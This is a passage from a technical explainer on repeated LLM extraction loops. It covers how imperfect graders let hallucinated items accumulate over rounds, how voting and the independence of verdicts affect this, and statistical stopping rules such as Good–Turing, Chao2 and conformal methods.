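F1 peaks at round four. Round five still adds about three true items, but it also adds six false ones, so only 35% of its additions are true. A batch raises F1 only if its true share is above half the current F1, a threshold of 39% here. F2, which gives recall more weight, peaks at round seven. Without the grader, F1 peaks at round two, so grading makes extra rounds more worthwhile, but it doesn't stop the later decline. After 20 rounds the list would hold about 90 true items and 120 false ones.

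This calculation assumes that each round produces new hallucinations. If the same 20 came back in every round and the grader always gave the same verdict on each, the list would never contain more than six errors, and precision would reach 0.93 by round five. Real tasks probably fall between these cases, with errors from memory varying more from round to round than misreadings of a text.

### Why new errors keep arriving

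Asking a model for more items pushes it to supply some. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, measured this with eight open-weight models and 558 real documents, each containing zero to six items of the requested kind. In some prompts, the output format included a minimum number of entries. For one email that contained a single request, the format required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, a neighbouring sentence that was not a request, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

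When a document had fewer items than the minimum, the share of lists with too many entries rose from 34.5% to 55.4%. Many of the extra entries were real text from the document, and 46.6% of the extra entries passed a check that they appeared there. A grader that only checks for matching text would have an f of nearly 0.5 on these entries.

Barali and Paudel also tried something close to a regeneration loop. If a list was shorter than the minimum, they sent it back once with the format checker's error message. After the message, 69.0% of these lists from Qwen3.5-9B had too many entries, up from 10.0% before it. For Kimi K3, the share was 78.3%, up from 14.0%. It is unsurprising that the models returned longer lists, since the message repeated the minimum. GraphRAG's gleaning prompt sets no number, but its claim about missing entities could have a similar effect.

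Even with no minimum, models returned at least one entry 34.9% of the time on the 105 documents with no true items. A late round is similar because there is little or nothing left to find. Telling the models to list only what was available cancelled the effect of the minimum on average, but they then left out 24.3% of true items, compared with 17.0% when there was no minimum.

Lists that models write from memory can deteriorate in the same way. Barali and Paudel cite an experiment in which Ivgi and colleagues asked models for 25 facts when at most 10 existed. The lists began with correct facts, moved on to invented ones and ended in repetition.

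### Precision over five rounds of searching

*ScholarGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured accumulation in a loop with a grader. For each of 200 research questions, the system had to find the relevant papers in a collection of 570,000. In every round, a model proposed new searches, read the titles and abstracts of the results, and decided which papers to keep. The system added these to the papers kept in earlier rounds.

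The table compares rounds one and five for three models. The last column is an estimate from the published averages.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | True share of papers added after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B with extended thinking | 0.375 → 0.482 | 0.292 → 0.290 | 0.33 → 0.36 | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.618 → 0.837 | 0.345 → 0.305 | 0.44 → 0.45 | 23% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.515 → 0.754 | 0.182 → 0.111 | 0.27 → 0.19 | 6% |

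All three models found more of the relevant papers, but the effect on F1 ranged from a modest gain to a clear loss. GPT-5.2's F1 peaked at round two and then barely moved, even though its recall rose by another 11 points. GLM-4.7's F1 fell from the start because only about one in 17 of the papers it added was on the gold list.

Shen and colleagues suggest that most models gradually become less strict, while extended thinking keeps them consistent. That may be true, but precision would also fall if the grader's standard stayed constant, as in the example above, because later searches return fewer relevant papers. The false items here were real papers, and some may have been relevant, since the gold lists averaged only 1.9 papers per question. The study is therefore good evidence that errors accumulate, but provides little evidence of how often a model invents papers.

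### One approval or a majority?

When an item recurs, the system can reuse its old verdict or grade it again. If it grades again, it needs a rule for combining the verdicts. Suppose the grader gives k independent verdicts on a hallucinated item and accepts it with probability f each time. The chance that at least one verdict accepts it is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

For an odd k, the chance that a majority accepts it is the sum, over every i from (k + 1)/2 to k, of

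C(k, i) × fⁱ × (1 − f)ᵏ⁻ⁱ,

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i verdicts out of k. With f = 0.3 and three verdicts, the first formula gives 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66 and the second gives 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.22. Replacing f with t gives the matching rates for true items.

| Rule for keeping an item | t | f |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| At least one of three accepts | 0.999 | 0.66 |
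| Majority of three accepts | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| All three accept | 0.73 | 0.03 |

Requiring a majority of approvals improves both rates, while requiring only one recovers nearly every true item but more than doubles the share of errors that get through. A loop can apply the single-approval rule by accident. If it grades every round's output afresh and keeps whatever passes, a hallucination that recurs in five rounds has an 83% chance of entering the list. With twenty such hallucinations, about 17 would end up in the list instead of six.

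These figures depend on the verdicts being independent. Suppose instead that f is 0.3 because the grader always accepts 30% of hallucinated items and always rejects the rest. All four rules then give f = 0.3, however many verdicts the system collects. The olanzapine relation could be an item of this kind.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) covers the cases in between by giving each answer its own probability, q, of passing a single check. As the number of votes grows, a majority eventually accepts every answer with q above one half and rejects every answer with q below it. Voting removes random variation, but it also makes the grader more likely to accept a wrong answer that usually passes.

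### How independent are real verdicts?

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared these rules on reasoning problems, using eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. The model solves a problem in separate steps and checks its answer. If it rejects the answer, it identifies the first wrong step and regenerates the solution from there. The table converts the paper's results with nine verdicts into t and f, and adds what independent verdicts would have produced.

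| Rule for accepting an answer | Measured t | Measured f | t if independent | f if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0.67 | 0.32 | – | – |
| At least one of nine accepts | 0.95 | 0.65 | above 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Majority of nine accepts | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| All nine accept | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

Checking nine times as much and following the majority verdict was barely better than relying on a single verdict. The other two rules reduced one kind of error only by increasing the other. Under every rule, the share of initially correct answers that the loop made wrong was larger than the share of initially wrong answers that it corrected. With a single verdict, these shares were 10.9% and 6.2%.

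Repeated checks can look much more independent. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, one run of the checker caught 36–41% of the 59 hallucinated answers that an audit later confirmed. Rejecting an answer if any of three runs flagged it raised this to 71–80%. Three independent runs that each caught 38% would together catch 76%, so the misses appear to have been mostly random.

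However, the audit covered only questions that at least one check had flagged, so it could not detect hallucinations that every run missed. Agreement didn't guarantee a correct rejection either. When the researchers compared four versions of the checker, only about half of the answers flagged by at least three versions were actually hallucinated.

Using different models as graders helps only to the extent that their errors differ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, so no voting rule could have corrected those items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

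Whether a majority helps also depends on the task. Iyengar compared one randomly chosen judge with a majority of nine calls to a pool of eight language models. On competition mathematics, the majority raised t from 0.931 to 0.955 and f from 0.507 to 0.534. Precision depends on t / f, and f grew by the larger factor, so the highest precision that resampling could reach fell slightly. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On graduate-level science questions, the majority cut f by a quarter and raised t by 7%, so the extra votes helped. A team can find out which case applies by collecting several verdicts per item on a labelled sample before using voting on everything.

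### A guarantee that assumes independence

Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026) prove in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* that repetition and voting can make some errors as rare as the user likes. Their method runs the same prompt N times, has a judge accept or reject each answer, and picks one of the accepted answers at random. If each run is correct with probability p, and all runs and verdicts are independent, three results follow.

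- The chance that every answer is wrong is (1 − p)ᴺ.
- The chance that the judge accepts nothing is (1 − pt − (1 − p)f)ᴺ.
- If a panel then votes on each accepted answer, the chance that the final choice is wrong is (1 − p)fF / (ptT + (1 − p)fF), where T and F are the panel's own true-accept and false-accept rates.

The first two probabilities shrink exponentially as N grows. In the third, F shrinks exponentially as the panel grows, if each judge's f is below one half.

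The experiments matched the formulas, but they were an easy test. Qwen3-4B had to return a particular word from a short sentence, such as the seventh, and was correct in 33% to 59% of runs, depending on the sentence. The judge was a program rather than a language model. It compared each output with the right answer and reversed its verdict at random a quarter of the time, which gives t = 0.75 and f = 0.25. Its errors were independent by design, so the match cannot show that a language model judge's errors would be independent too.

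The second result is also weaker than it looks, because accepting a wrong answer counts as success. On the hardest of the three sentences, with p = 0.33, all ten runs would be wrong 1.8% of the time, yet the formula gives only a 0.5% chance that the judge accepts nothing. The chance that the judge accepts no *correct* answer is 5.8%.

The third result does not depend on N, so more runs cannot make the final choice more reliable. For the same sentence, the choice would be wrong 40% of the time with one judge and 3.4% of the time after a vote by nine more. Now suppose the judge accepts one in five wrong answers every time it sees them, while f is still 0.25 overall. The error rate then cannot fall below 35%, however many judges vote.

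Assuming independence is reasonable for the generator, because each run starts afresh from the same prompt. Samanta and colleagues' results show that it is much less reasonable for repeated verdicts on one item. The setting also differs from list extraction, because choosing a single answer discards the other accepted ones, while a growing list keeps every false item that passes.

### Why later rounds are harder to grade

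The limit on resampling with an imperfect verifier was already known in a simpler setting. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied programs that a model rewrites until one passes a set of tests. A coding benchmark's original tests decided which programs were accepted, and a much larger set determined which were really correct. For a single task, the share of accepted programs that are correct follows the earlier formula for precision after filtering, so it does not change with the number of attempts. A weak model can therefore be less reliable than a single attempt by a strong model, even with unlimited attempts.

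Across many tasks, accepted answers are wrong more often as the number of attempts grows, because the easy tasks leave the loop first. Suppose the grader accepts 90% of right answers (t = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (f = 0.3). An accepted answer is then wrong 4% of the time if the generator is right in 90% of its attempts, but 44% of the time if it is right in only 30%. The grader's error rates are the same in both cases, but the harder tasks that remain produce more wrong answers for it to accept.

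Stroebl and colleagues calculated how many attempts are worthwhile if a correct program earns one point and an incorrect one that passes the tests loses four. For all four models they compared, the best limit was five attempts or fewer, even with free computation. With a large enough penalty for errors, the best limit was zero. The share of errors rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama models. Their verifier never rejected a correct program, so these experiments do not measure the loss of true items.

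Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts rechecked solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted, and judged 28% of them wrong when the problem had taken two attempts, 35% after three or four, and 49% after five to eight. Qwen2.5-72B checked the same solutions and judged only 6.7%, 9.5% and 12.6% wrong. A model used to audit a loop may therefore detect the trend but badly underestimate the number of errors. Some of the solutions the experts rejected may have had the right answer but faulty reasoning, which matters less when only the item itself goes into a list.

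In Samanta and colleagues' loop, the grader also became worse at recognising correct answers. Samanta and colleagues grouped problems by the round in which the model finally accepted an answer. In later groups, the model flagged more of the wrong answers but approved far fewer of the correct ones. Most problems left the loop early, and the researchers describe those that remained as systematically harder.

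Part of this decline is a selection effect. A correct answer stays in the loop only if the grader has rejected it, so the correct answers that remain tend to be ones the grader is more likely to reject. Suppose the grader accepts half of all correct answers 95% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. Its t is 0.725 at first, but only 0.54 on the correct answers it has rejected once. Regrading rejected list items would have the same problem.

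The damage was concentrated in runs that ended without a clear approval. The loop made 2.5% of initially correct answers wrong in runs where the model accepted an answer, compared with 77.4% in runs where it ran out of attempts. Samanta and colleagues therefore restored the original answer whenever a run ended without approval. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the loop lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 65% to 46% without this safeguard and raised it from 65% to 67% with it. The equivalent safeguard for extraction is to let later rounds add items but never replace ones that the grader has already accepted.

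A stronger generator does not necessarily make the grader's task easier. Iyengar found that the coding benchmark's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open-weight model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues report more false positives from weaker models, but they measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, which also depends on how often the model is right. At Iyengar's rates, if the stronger model were right 90% of the time and the weaker one 10%, about 3% of the stronger model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with about 12% of the weaker one's. Better models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes are harder to catch, so f needs to be measured again when the generator changes.

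Iyengar also found that the best filter strictness depends on the number of attempts. On real software problems, filtering a single attempt lowered the share solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because when the filter rejected a correct solution, there was no other attempt to use instead. The best plan used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter filter for four or more.

A list may also need a stricter cut-off in later rounds because a smaller share of the new items is true. In the easy/hard example, 75% of the items in round one are true, but only 15% of the new items in round five are. An item that passes the same grader therefore has a 90% chance of being true in round one and a 35% chance in round five. A cut-off calibrated on first-round output will be too lenient later unless the calibration sample also includes new items from later rounds.

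## When does a regeneration loop stop finding new items, and when should it be stopped?

A regeneration loop *saturates* when further rounds add few or no new items. It can saturate while true items are still missing, and it may never saturate if the model keeps inventing items. Most systems therefore need a stopping rule. They run a fixed number of rounds, stop after several rounds with nothing new, ask the model whether anything is missing, or estimate how many items remain unseen.

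### A fixed number of rounds

A fixed limit on the number of rounds keeps compute predictable, but the best limit depends on the generator, the grader and the document. In the easy/hard example, F1 peaked at round four, and it would peak earlier with a generator that found the hard items sooner.

In *LEC-KG*, Zeng, Piao and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a loop runs past its limit. Their system extracts relations from Chinese reports on the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. DeepSeek-V3 proposes the relations, and a second program scores how well each one fits the patterns in those already accepted. In each round, the system accepts the top-scoring 30% and rejects the bottom 25%. The rest go back to the language model with sentences from the report and suggestions for a better relation label. The scoring program then retrains on the accepted relations.

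The published counts don't support the paper's claim that the number of accepted relations is stable by round three or four. The finished system stops at round four.

| Round | Accepted relations | Precision | F1 (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 29.1% | 22% |
| 3 | 1,530 | 34.0% | 32% |
| 4 | 1,965 | 34.9% | 37% |
| 5 | 2,060 | 36.7% | 40% |
| 6 | 1,905 | 35.7% | 37% |
| 9 | 1,400 | 28.0% | 25% |

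The last column assumes that the counts refer to the test report, whose gold list has 1,758 relations. If so, round four has a recall of 39.0% and an F1 of 36.8%, which match the paper's main results. The count grew by 28% between rounds three and four, peaked at round five and then fell, so it never levelled off. The count can fall because the system apparently rescores earlier relations instead of only adding new ones.

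Zeng and colleagues suggest that the scoring program overfitted, learning accidental patterns in its training data and beginning to reject sound relations. They chose round four to leave a margin before the decline. Their automatic rule stops the loop when the count grows by less than 1%, which would have happened at round six, just after the peak. The rule works here only because the decline shows up in the count, whereas in a loop that never removes items, the count would keep rising while precision fell.

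### Waiting for rounds with nothing new

One empty round, or even a few, is weak evidence that the loop has run out of new items. Suppose each round has a probability p of returning something new. The chance of n empty rounds in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the *rule of three*. After n empty rounds, a user can be 95% confident that fewer than 3/n of future rounds would return anything new.

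*Bellman Language Models* (2026) applies the rule to an AI agent's conversations, which a program collects until no new kind of decision comes up. Accepting a 2% chance that a future conversation contains something new requires 150 consecutive conversations with nothing new. Extraction loops rarely run for more than a few rounds. After three empty rounds, the approximation gives an upper limit of 100%, which rules out nothing, and the exact calculation gives 63%. Three empty rounds are therefore compatible with a loop in which each round has a 50% chance of finding something new.

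The chance of an empty round also depends on how many items are missing. If ten are missing and each has a 30% chance of turning up in any round, three empty rounds in a row are almost impossible. If each has only a 5% chance, the probability of three empty rounds is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

The rule of three assumes that the user fixes n in advance and that future rounds resemble past ones. Checking the rule after every round gives somewhat less than 95% confidence. The count of empty rounds should restart after any change to the prompt or the model.

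Hallucinated items can instead keep the loop from stopping. In the easy/hard example, six of them pass the grader in every round, so no round is empty and the loop never stops. The wording of the prompt can add to this. In Barali and Paudel's experiments, requiring a minimum number of items made models pad their lists. A round that returns something new is therefore poor evidence that true items remain, especially if the prompt pushed the model to find more.

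### Asking the model whether anything is missing

GraphRAG's gleaning loop prompts the model after each pass to say whether it missed any entities, and the answer determines whether the loop continues. *ROGRAG* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of this rule in a system that answers questions about seed science. Both versions start with an ordinary extraction.

- *Ask first*: the program asks whether the model needs to extract more, and runs another pass only if the answer is yes.
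- *Extract first*: the program tells the model that there may be more entities, runs another pass, and only then asks whether to continue.

The second version therefore always makes at least one extra pass. The generator was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model. The setup in the last row of the table also uses a better prompt, which specifies the entity types and divides up the examples.

| Version | Entities | Relations | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions |
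|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 20,739 | 19,857 | 0.61 |
| Extract first | 21,838 | 26,847 | 0.69 |
| Extract first, better prompt | 29,086 | 35,750 | 0.74 |

Reversing the order added 5% more entities and 35% more relations, so the model had probably been marking its lists complete too early. Judging by the accuracy figures, at least some of the additions were useful. The better prompt then added more entities than reversing the order had.

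Nobody compared the extra relations with a gold list. Wang and colleagues argue that wrong entities do little harm because they are unconnected to the rest of the graph, so searches seldom reach them. That argument holds for a question-answering system, but a user who reads the list will still see the wrong entities. The test also covered only one small model and one subject, and a stronger model may judge its own lists better. It is safer to always run a second pass and use the model's answer only to decide whether to run a third.

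### Good–Turing: how likely is the next draw to be new?

Statisticians have long estimated what a sample has missed, such as how many of a forest's species a survey did not record. Their methods use the number of items seen only once or twice. If many items have turned up only once, others have probably not turned up yet.

Suppose a program draws t items one at a time and N₁ of them appear exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next draw is new is

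N₁ / t.

To see why, suppose we remove one draw from the sample. Its item would have been new if it appears in none of the other draws, and the share of draws for which this is true is N₁ / t.

An extraction round returns a whole list, so the equivalent is to leave out one round at a time. In the easy/hard example, three rounds find 82.8 true items on average, of which 23.4 appear in only one round. Dividing 23.4 by three gives a forecast of 7.8 new true items in the next round, but the fourth round adds 5.2. The forecast is too high because leaving out one of three rounds measures what a third round adds to the other two, which is exactly 7.8. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) reports that the estimate for single draws is likewise correct on average for a sample one draw smaller, and that its bias is at most 1/t.

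Random error is a bigger problem than bias. McCabe and Huang note that methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty typically use only about ten samples. The error bound they cite implies that, with ten samples, the typical error is roughly 25 percentage points in the worst case. The estimated chance that the next answer will be new is 100% if all ten answers are different, and zero if no answer appears exactly once.

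The estimate also counts hallucinated items. If each round adds 20 new hallucinated items and no grader removes them, 83.4 items appear in only one round, so the forecast is 27.8 new items. The fourth round brings 25.2, fairly close to the forecast, but 20 of them are false.

### Chao2: how many items has the loop missed?

Good–Turing estimates the chance that the next draw will be new, while estimators named after the statistician Anne Chao estimate the total number of species, which here means distinct items. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) explains that Chao1 assumes one species per observation and counts every occurrence, while Chao2 allows several species per observation and records only whether each was present. Chao2 fits repeated extraction because each round returns a list, and an item listed twice in one round should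 count once.

Let S be the number of distinct items found in m rounds, Q₁ the number found in exactly one round and Q₂ the number found in exactly two. The estimated total is

S + (m − 1)/m × Q₁² / (2Q₂).

The second term is a lower limit on the number of unseen items. If an item has probability p of appearing in a round, then, on average and summing over all items,

- the number never seen is Q₀ = Σ (1 − p)ᵐ
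- Q₁ = m × Σ p(1 − p)ᵐ⁻¹
- Q₂ = m(m − 1)/2 × Σ p²(1 − p)ᵐ⁻².

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products, gives

(Σ p(1 − p)ᵐ⁻¹)² ≤ Σ (1 − p)ᵐ × Σ p²(1 − p)ᵐ⁻².

Substituting the three quantities and rearranging gives Q₀ ≥ (m − 1)/m × Q₁² / (2Q₂). The two sides are equal when every item has the same p. Otherwise the estimate is too low.

The table applies Chao2 to three rounds of the easy/hard example, with t = 0.9, f = 0.3 and a grader whose verdict on a given item never changes.

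| What the program counts | Found (S) | In one round (Q₁) | In two rounds (Q₂) | Chao2 total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True items only | 82.8 | 23.4 | 21.6 | 91 | 100 |
| Everything, no grader | 142.8 | 83.4 | 21.6 | 250 | 100 |
| Everything the grader keeps | 92.5 | 39.1 | 19.4 | 119 | 90 |

With true items alone, Chao2 estimates that about 8 are still missing, but the real number is 17. The estimate is too low because easy items contribute 12 of the 21.6 items in Q₂, which makes items in general look easy to find again. If the program could apply the formula to the 50 hard items alone, it would get 17.

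Without a grader, the estimate is two and a half times the real total. Each hallucinated item appears in only one round, so it looks just like a rare true item, and the formula squares the number of items that appear only once. A user who trusted the estimate would expect over 100 more items and keep the loop running.

Grading reduces the error but doesn't remove it. After three rounds, Chao2 estimates that about 26 items remain, but there are only 15.5 true items left that the grader would accept. Its estimate of the total is also no longer a lower limit on the number of true items, because it includes 18 hallucinated items already in the list and an allowance for more.

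False items that recur inflate the estimate much less. If the same 20 hallucinated items appeared in every round, the unfiltered estimate would be 111, because they would add only 20 to the total.

Aliases cause the same problem as one-off errors. An item that appears once under each of two names counts as two items seen once each instead of one item seen twice. That raises Q₁ and lowers Q₂, and both changes increase the estimate, so the program needs to merge aliases before counting.

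The formula can also fail when counts are small, because it divides by zero if no item appears in exactly two rounds. *CONSIGN* (2025) gives the usual correction for Chao1, which replaces Q₁² / (2Q₂) with Q₁(Q₁ − 1) / (2(Q₂ + 1)). With ten items seen once and none seen twice, the corrected formula estimates 45 unseen items. That estimate depends heavily on one or two chance repeats, since a single item seen twice would halve it.

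*Knowing when to stop* (2025) uses Chao's method to estimate how complete a catalogue of medieval chants is, partly because the method gives a lower limit, which is unlikely to exaggerate the value of further cataloguing. The estimate alone doesn't show how fast new chants are appearing, so the paper also plots an *accumulation curve*, the number of distinct chants against the number of records. An extraction loop can plot the same curve by round, but it should include only items that someone has checked, because hallucinated items can keep the curve rising after new true items stop appearing.

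### Verifying before counting

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents KnowSum, a method that estimates how many facts a model knows but has not yet listed.

1. Run the same prompt many times.
2. Remove invalid answers by looking them up in outside sources.
3. Merge answers that refer to the same thing.
4. Count how many items appeared once, twice, three times and so on.
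5. Use those counts to predict how many new items further runs would produce.

Steps 2 and 3 address hallucinations and aliases, the two main distortions in the Chao2 example. In one experiment, nine models each listed 20 mathematical theorems per query over 30,000 queries. The program checked the names against Wikipedia, MathSciNet and ProofWiki, and treated two names as the same theorem if they led to the same page. In another experiment, the models listed 50 human diseases per query over 3,000 queries, and the program used a medical database to check the names and match aliases.

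Step 5 uses a smoothed version of Good–Turing. For a future sample r times the size of the first, it predicts

h₁N₁ + h₂N₂ + … + hₖNₖ

new items, where Nₛ is the number of items seen exactly s times and the weights hₛ depend on r and k. The basic version of the method has weights that alternate in sign and grow as powers of r, so small changes in the counts cause huge swings in the prediction. Smoothing shrinks the weights for larger s.

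GPT-4o listed 702 valid theorems, 59% of the 1,189 that the method estimated it could list. In Li and colleagues' main results for theorems and diseases, models expressed between 19% and 100% of their estimated knowledge. Only 14 of the 36 values lie between 20% and 50%, the range that Li and colleagues describe as typical.

Some of the estimates also contradict each other. For Mistral-7B, the estimate is 1,723 for diseases that affect a particular part of the body but only 1,276 for all human diseases, which include them. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, it is 515 for theorems but 478 for a wider group that includes theorems. The likely cause is the long extrapolation, because the method predicts what would appear in 100 times as many queries. Deciding whether to run a loop for another round or two requires a much shorter extrapolation.

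An estimate is also limited to what the sampling method can produce. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) used Chao's formula to estimate how many useful instructions for a prompt they had not yet found. They collected candidates from the web, a language model and a program that optimises prompts, and kept only those that repeatedly improved the results. Their forecasts of further improvement, made partway through a run, were off by about 5%. They note that the forecasts cover only what those three sources would still produce, not every useful instruction that exists, and that items drawn in one batch are not fully independent.

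### Stopping rules set on labelled examples

The rules so far use only the loop's own output, but a team with labelled examples can choose a rule that has worked on them. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023), by Victor Quach and colleagues, introduced this approach for language models. Its method samples answers to a question until a stopping rule is satisfied, and uses questions with known answers to set the rule so that the resulting set contains a correct answer at a chosen rate.

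Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, identify a limit on this guarantee. If the model produces the right answer within the allowed number of samples for only 70% of questions, no stopping rule can raise that to 90%. Their method, conformal prediction with a query oracle, lets the set include an entry meaning "everything else", which covers answers the model has not produced. They aim to meet the target while using that entry as rarely as possible.

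The method keeps sampling as long as another answer would noticeably reduce the chance that the right one is still unseen. After t draws, the average reduction from one more is Σ p²(1 − p)ᵗ, where p is the probability of each possible answer. The expected number of answers seen exactly twice, N₂, is t(t − 1)/2 × Σ p²(1 − p)ᵗ⁻². The reduction is therefore about

2N₂ / t².

If three answers have appeared exactly twice after 10 draws (N₂ = 3), the next draw should reduce the unseen probability by about 0.06. If two have done so after 20 draws, the reduction is about 0.01. The stopping threshold is set to keep the average number of draws per question within budget, so the method uses more draws on questions where they help. The estimate is unreliable at first, because N₂ is zero both when every answer is new and when every answer has appeared many times.

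The table shows how often each method needed the "everything else" entry when all the methods used about the same number of samples on average. SCOPE-Gen is a later variant of Conformal Language Modeling.

| Task | Target rate | Conformal Language Modeling | SCOPE-Gen | Query oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| School maths problems | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
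| Reasoning about dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

Noorani and colleagues had to add the entry to the two older methods, which were not designed for it, so the comparison somewhat favours their own method. All the questions also had a single right answer, so one correct sample was enough, whereas a list must include every true item.

A similar calculation could set the number of rounds for lists. A team would run the loop for many rounds on labelled documents and record the round in which each document first reached, say, 80% recall. It would then pick one of these round numbers the way conformal factuality picks a cut-off. With 19 documents and an acceptable failure rate of 10%, it would pick the 18th-smallest. If a new document resembles the labelled ones, it has at least a 90% chance of reaching 80% recall by that round. If too many of the labelled documents never reach 80%, perhaps because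 the grader rejects too many true items, no number of rounds gives this guarantee.

A different approach is to stop once every common item has turned up. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, estimate the highest probability of appearing in a round among all the items not yet seen. The loop stops when an upper limit on that probability falls below a level that the user has chosen. If there are M possible items, n independent rounds and an error rate α, the simplest upper limit is

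ln(M / α) / n.

Karim and Uzuner's nursing task has 193 permitted concepts, so with α = 0.05 the limit falls below 0.3 only after 28 rounds. Colombi and colleagues also derive tighter limits from the observed counts. They prove that when the number of possible items is unlimited, as with free-text findings, no useful limit can depend on n and α alone, so it must also use the counts.

This rule has the advantage of not counting rare items. Rules based on estimates of how complete a sample is can stop sampling too early or far too late when errors create many false rare categories, as happens in DNA sequencing. Colombi and colleagues report that their rule stays stable in such conditions, and one-off hallucinations should have a similarly small effect on it. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for modal missing species and features* (2026) extends the rule with a statistical model of how common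 the items are. Both versions depend on the probability that the language model returns an item. That probability is zero for a true item the model never returns, so both versions ignore it.

For many teams, the most practical method is to check a sample of the new items from the latest round. If keeping a false item is as bad as missing a true one, a round is worth adding when more than half of its new items are true. In the easy/hard example, 54% of the new items that pass the grader in round three are true, but only 44% in round four, so the team would discard round four's additions and stop. If missing a true item is three times as bad as keeping a false one, the threshold drops to 25%, and the loop should continue through round six. This check needs no gold list because it uses only items the loop has returned.

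### Loops that end and loops that don't

In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) studied loops with no limit on the number of rounds. The loop starts with one entity, such as the Babylonian king Hammurabi, and prompts a model for all its knowledge of that entity as triples. Each new named entity in the answers becomes the subject of another prompt, and the loop ends when no new entities remain. The prompt restricts the topic and tells the model to return an empty list if it has no knowledge of the subject.

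An earlier version of this method, which did not restrict the topic, collected 101 million triples from GPT-4o mini before stopping at a limit set by the method's developers. The new experiments tested whether a loop restricted to one topic would end by itself. The table shows the results for ancient Babylon.

| Model | Runs that ended | Average time | Entities | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 of 10 | 3 hours | 1,670 | 11,671 |
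| gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 2 | 1 hour | 960 | 5,689 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 of 2 | 1 hour | 737 | 4,131 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 of 2 | 96 hours | 440,000 | 2.5 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 2 | 96 hours | 190,000 | 1.2 million |
| Teuken 7B | 0 of 2 | 96 hours | 5,199 | 16,550 |

The 96-hour runs were still going when the researchers stopped them. GPT-4.1 mini finished all its runs on the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and on the DAX 40, an index of German companies.

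The loops that did not end had mostly left the topic or started inventing names. Llama 4 Scout made up database identifiers and moved on to the Central Bank of Iraq, founded in 1947. Teuken kept adding a syllable to a king's name, and each longer version counted as a new entity. GPT-4.1 mini had a milder form of the problem in Italian, German and French, where it kept generating variations such as "government of Elam" and "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". A better test of whether two names refer to the same thing might have ended those runs.

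The table shows that the same stopping rule can end one model's loop in an hour and leave another's running for days. It is a poor guide to which current models would finish, because the models tested date from 2025 or earlier and five of the six had only two runs each.

The fact that a run ended also did not show that it was complete. Giordano and Razniewski repeated the GPT-4.1 mini runs ten times per topic with the same settings and measured the overlap between pairs of runs using *Jaccard similarity*, the number of entities in both runs divided by the number in at least one. It averaged 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for the television series and 0.51 for the stock index.

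If two runs are the same size and have a Jaccard similarity of J, each shares 2J / (1 + J) of its entities with the other. That is about half for Babylon, 58% for the series and 68% for the index. The paper puts the Babylon share at only about a third because it treats the similarity of 0.33 as the share itself. Some of the remaining entities also appear in both runs, but under different names. With a looser test that matched entities by similar meaning, 58% of the Babylon entities had a match.

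For two rounds of equal size, Chao2 simplifies to the size of one round divided by the fraction of items the two rounds share. GPT-4.1 mini returned 1,670 entities per run on Babylon, and about half were shared between runs, so it could produce an estimated 3,400 distinct names. The looser match lowers the estimate to about 2,900. A loop that ended by itself therefore returned only about half to three fifths of the names the model could produce. These totals include any hallucinated entities, since the study did not measure accuracy.

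Obscure entities varied the most between runs. Jaccard similarity was 0.51 for the best-known quarter of the Babylon entities and 0.22 for those not in Wikidata, a public database. Some of the entities not in Wikidata may have been invented. But an entity could also be missing from a run because the loop never queried the entity that would have led to it, so one early omission can remove a whole branch of later discoveries. Starting again from a different entity is therefore a reasonable way to look for more, although in these experiments it produced about the same overlap as an ordinary repeat.

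### Why a round comes back empty

A round can return nothing new for three reasons. The source may contain no more true items, the model may be unable to find the rest, or the new output may be too similar to the old. The loop should stop in the first case, but in the other two, changing the method could recover more items.

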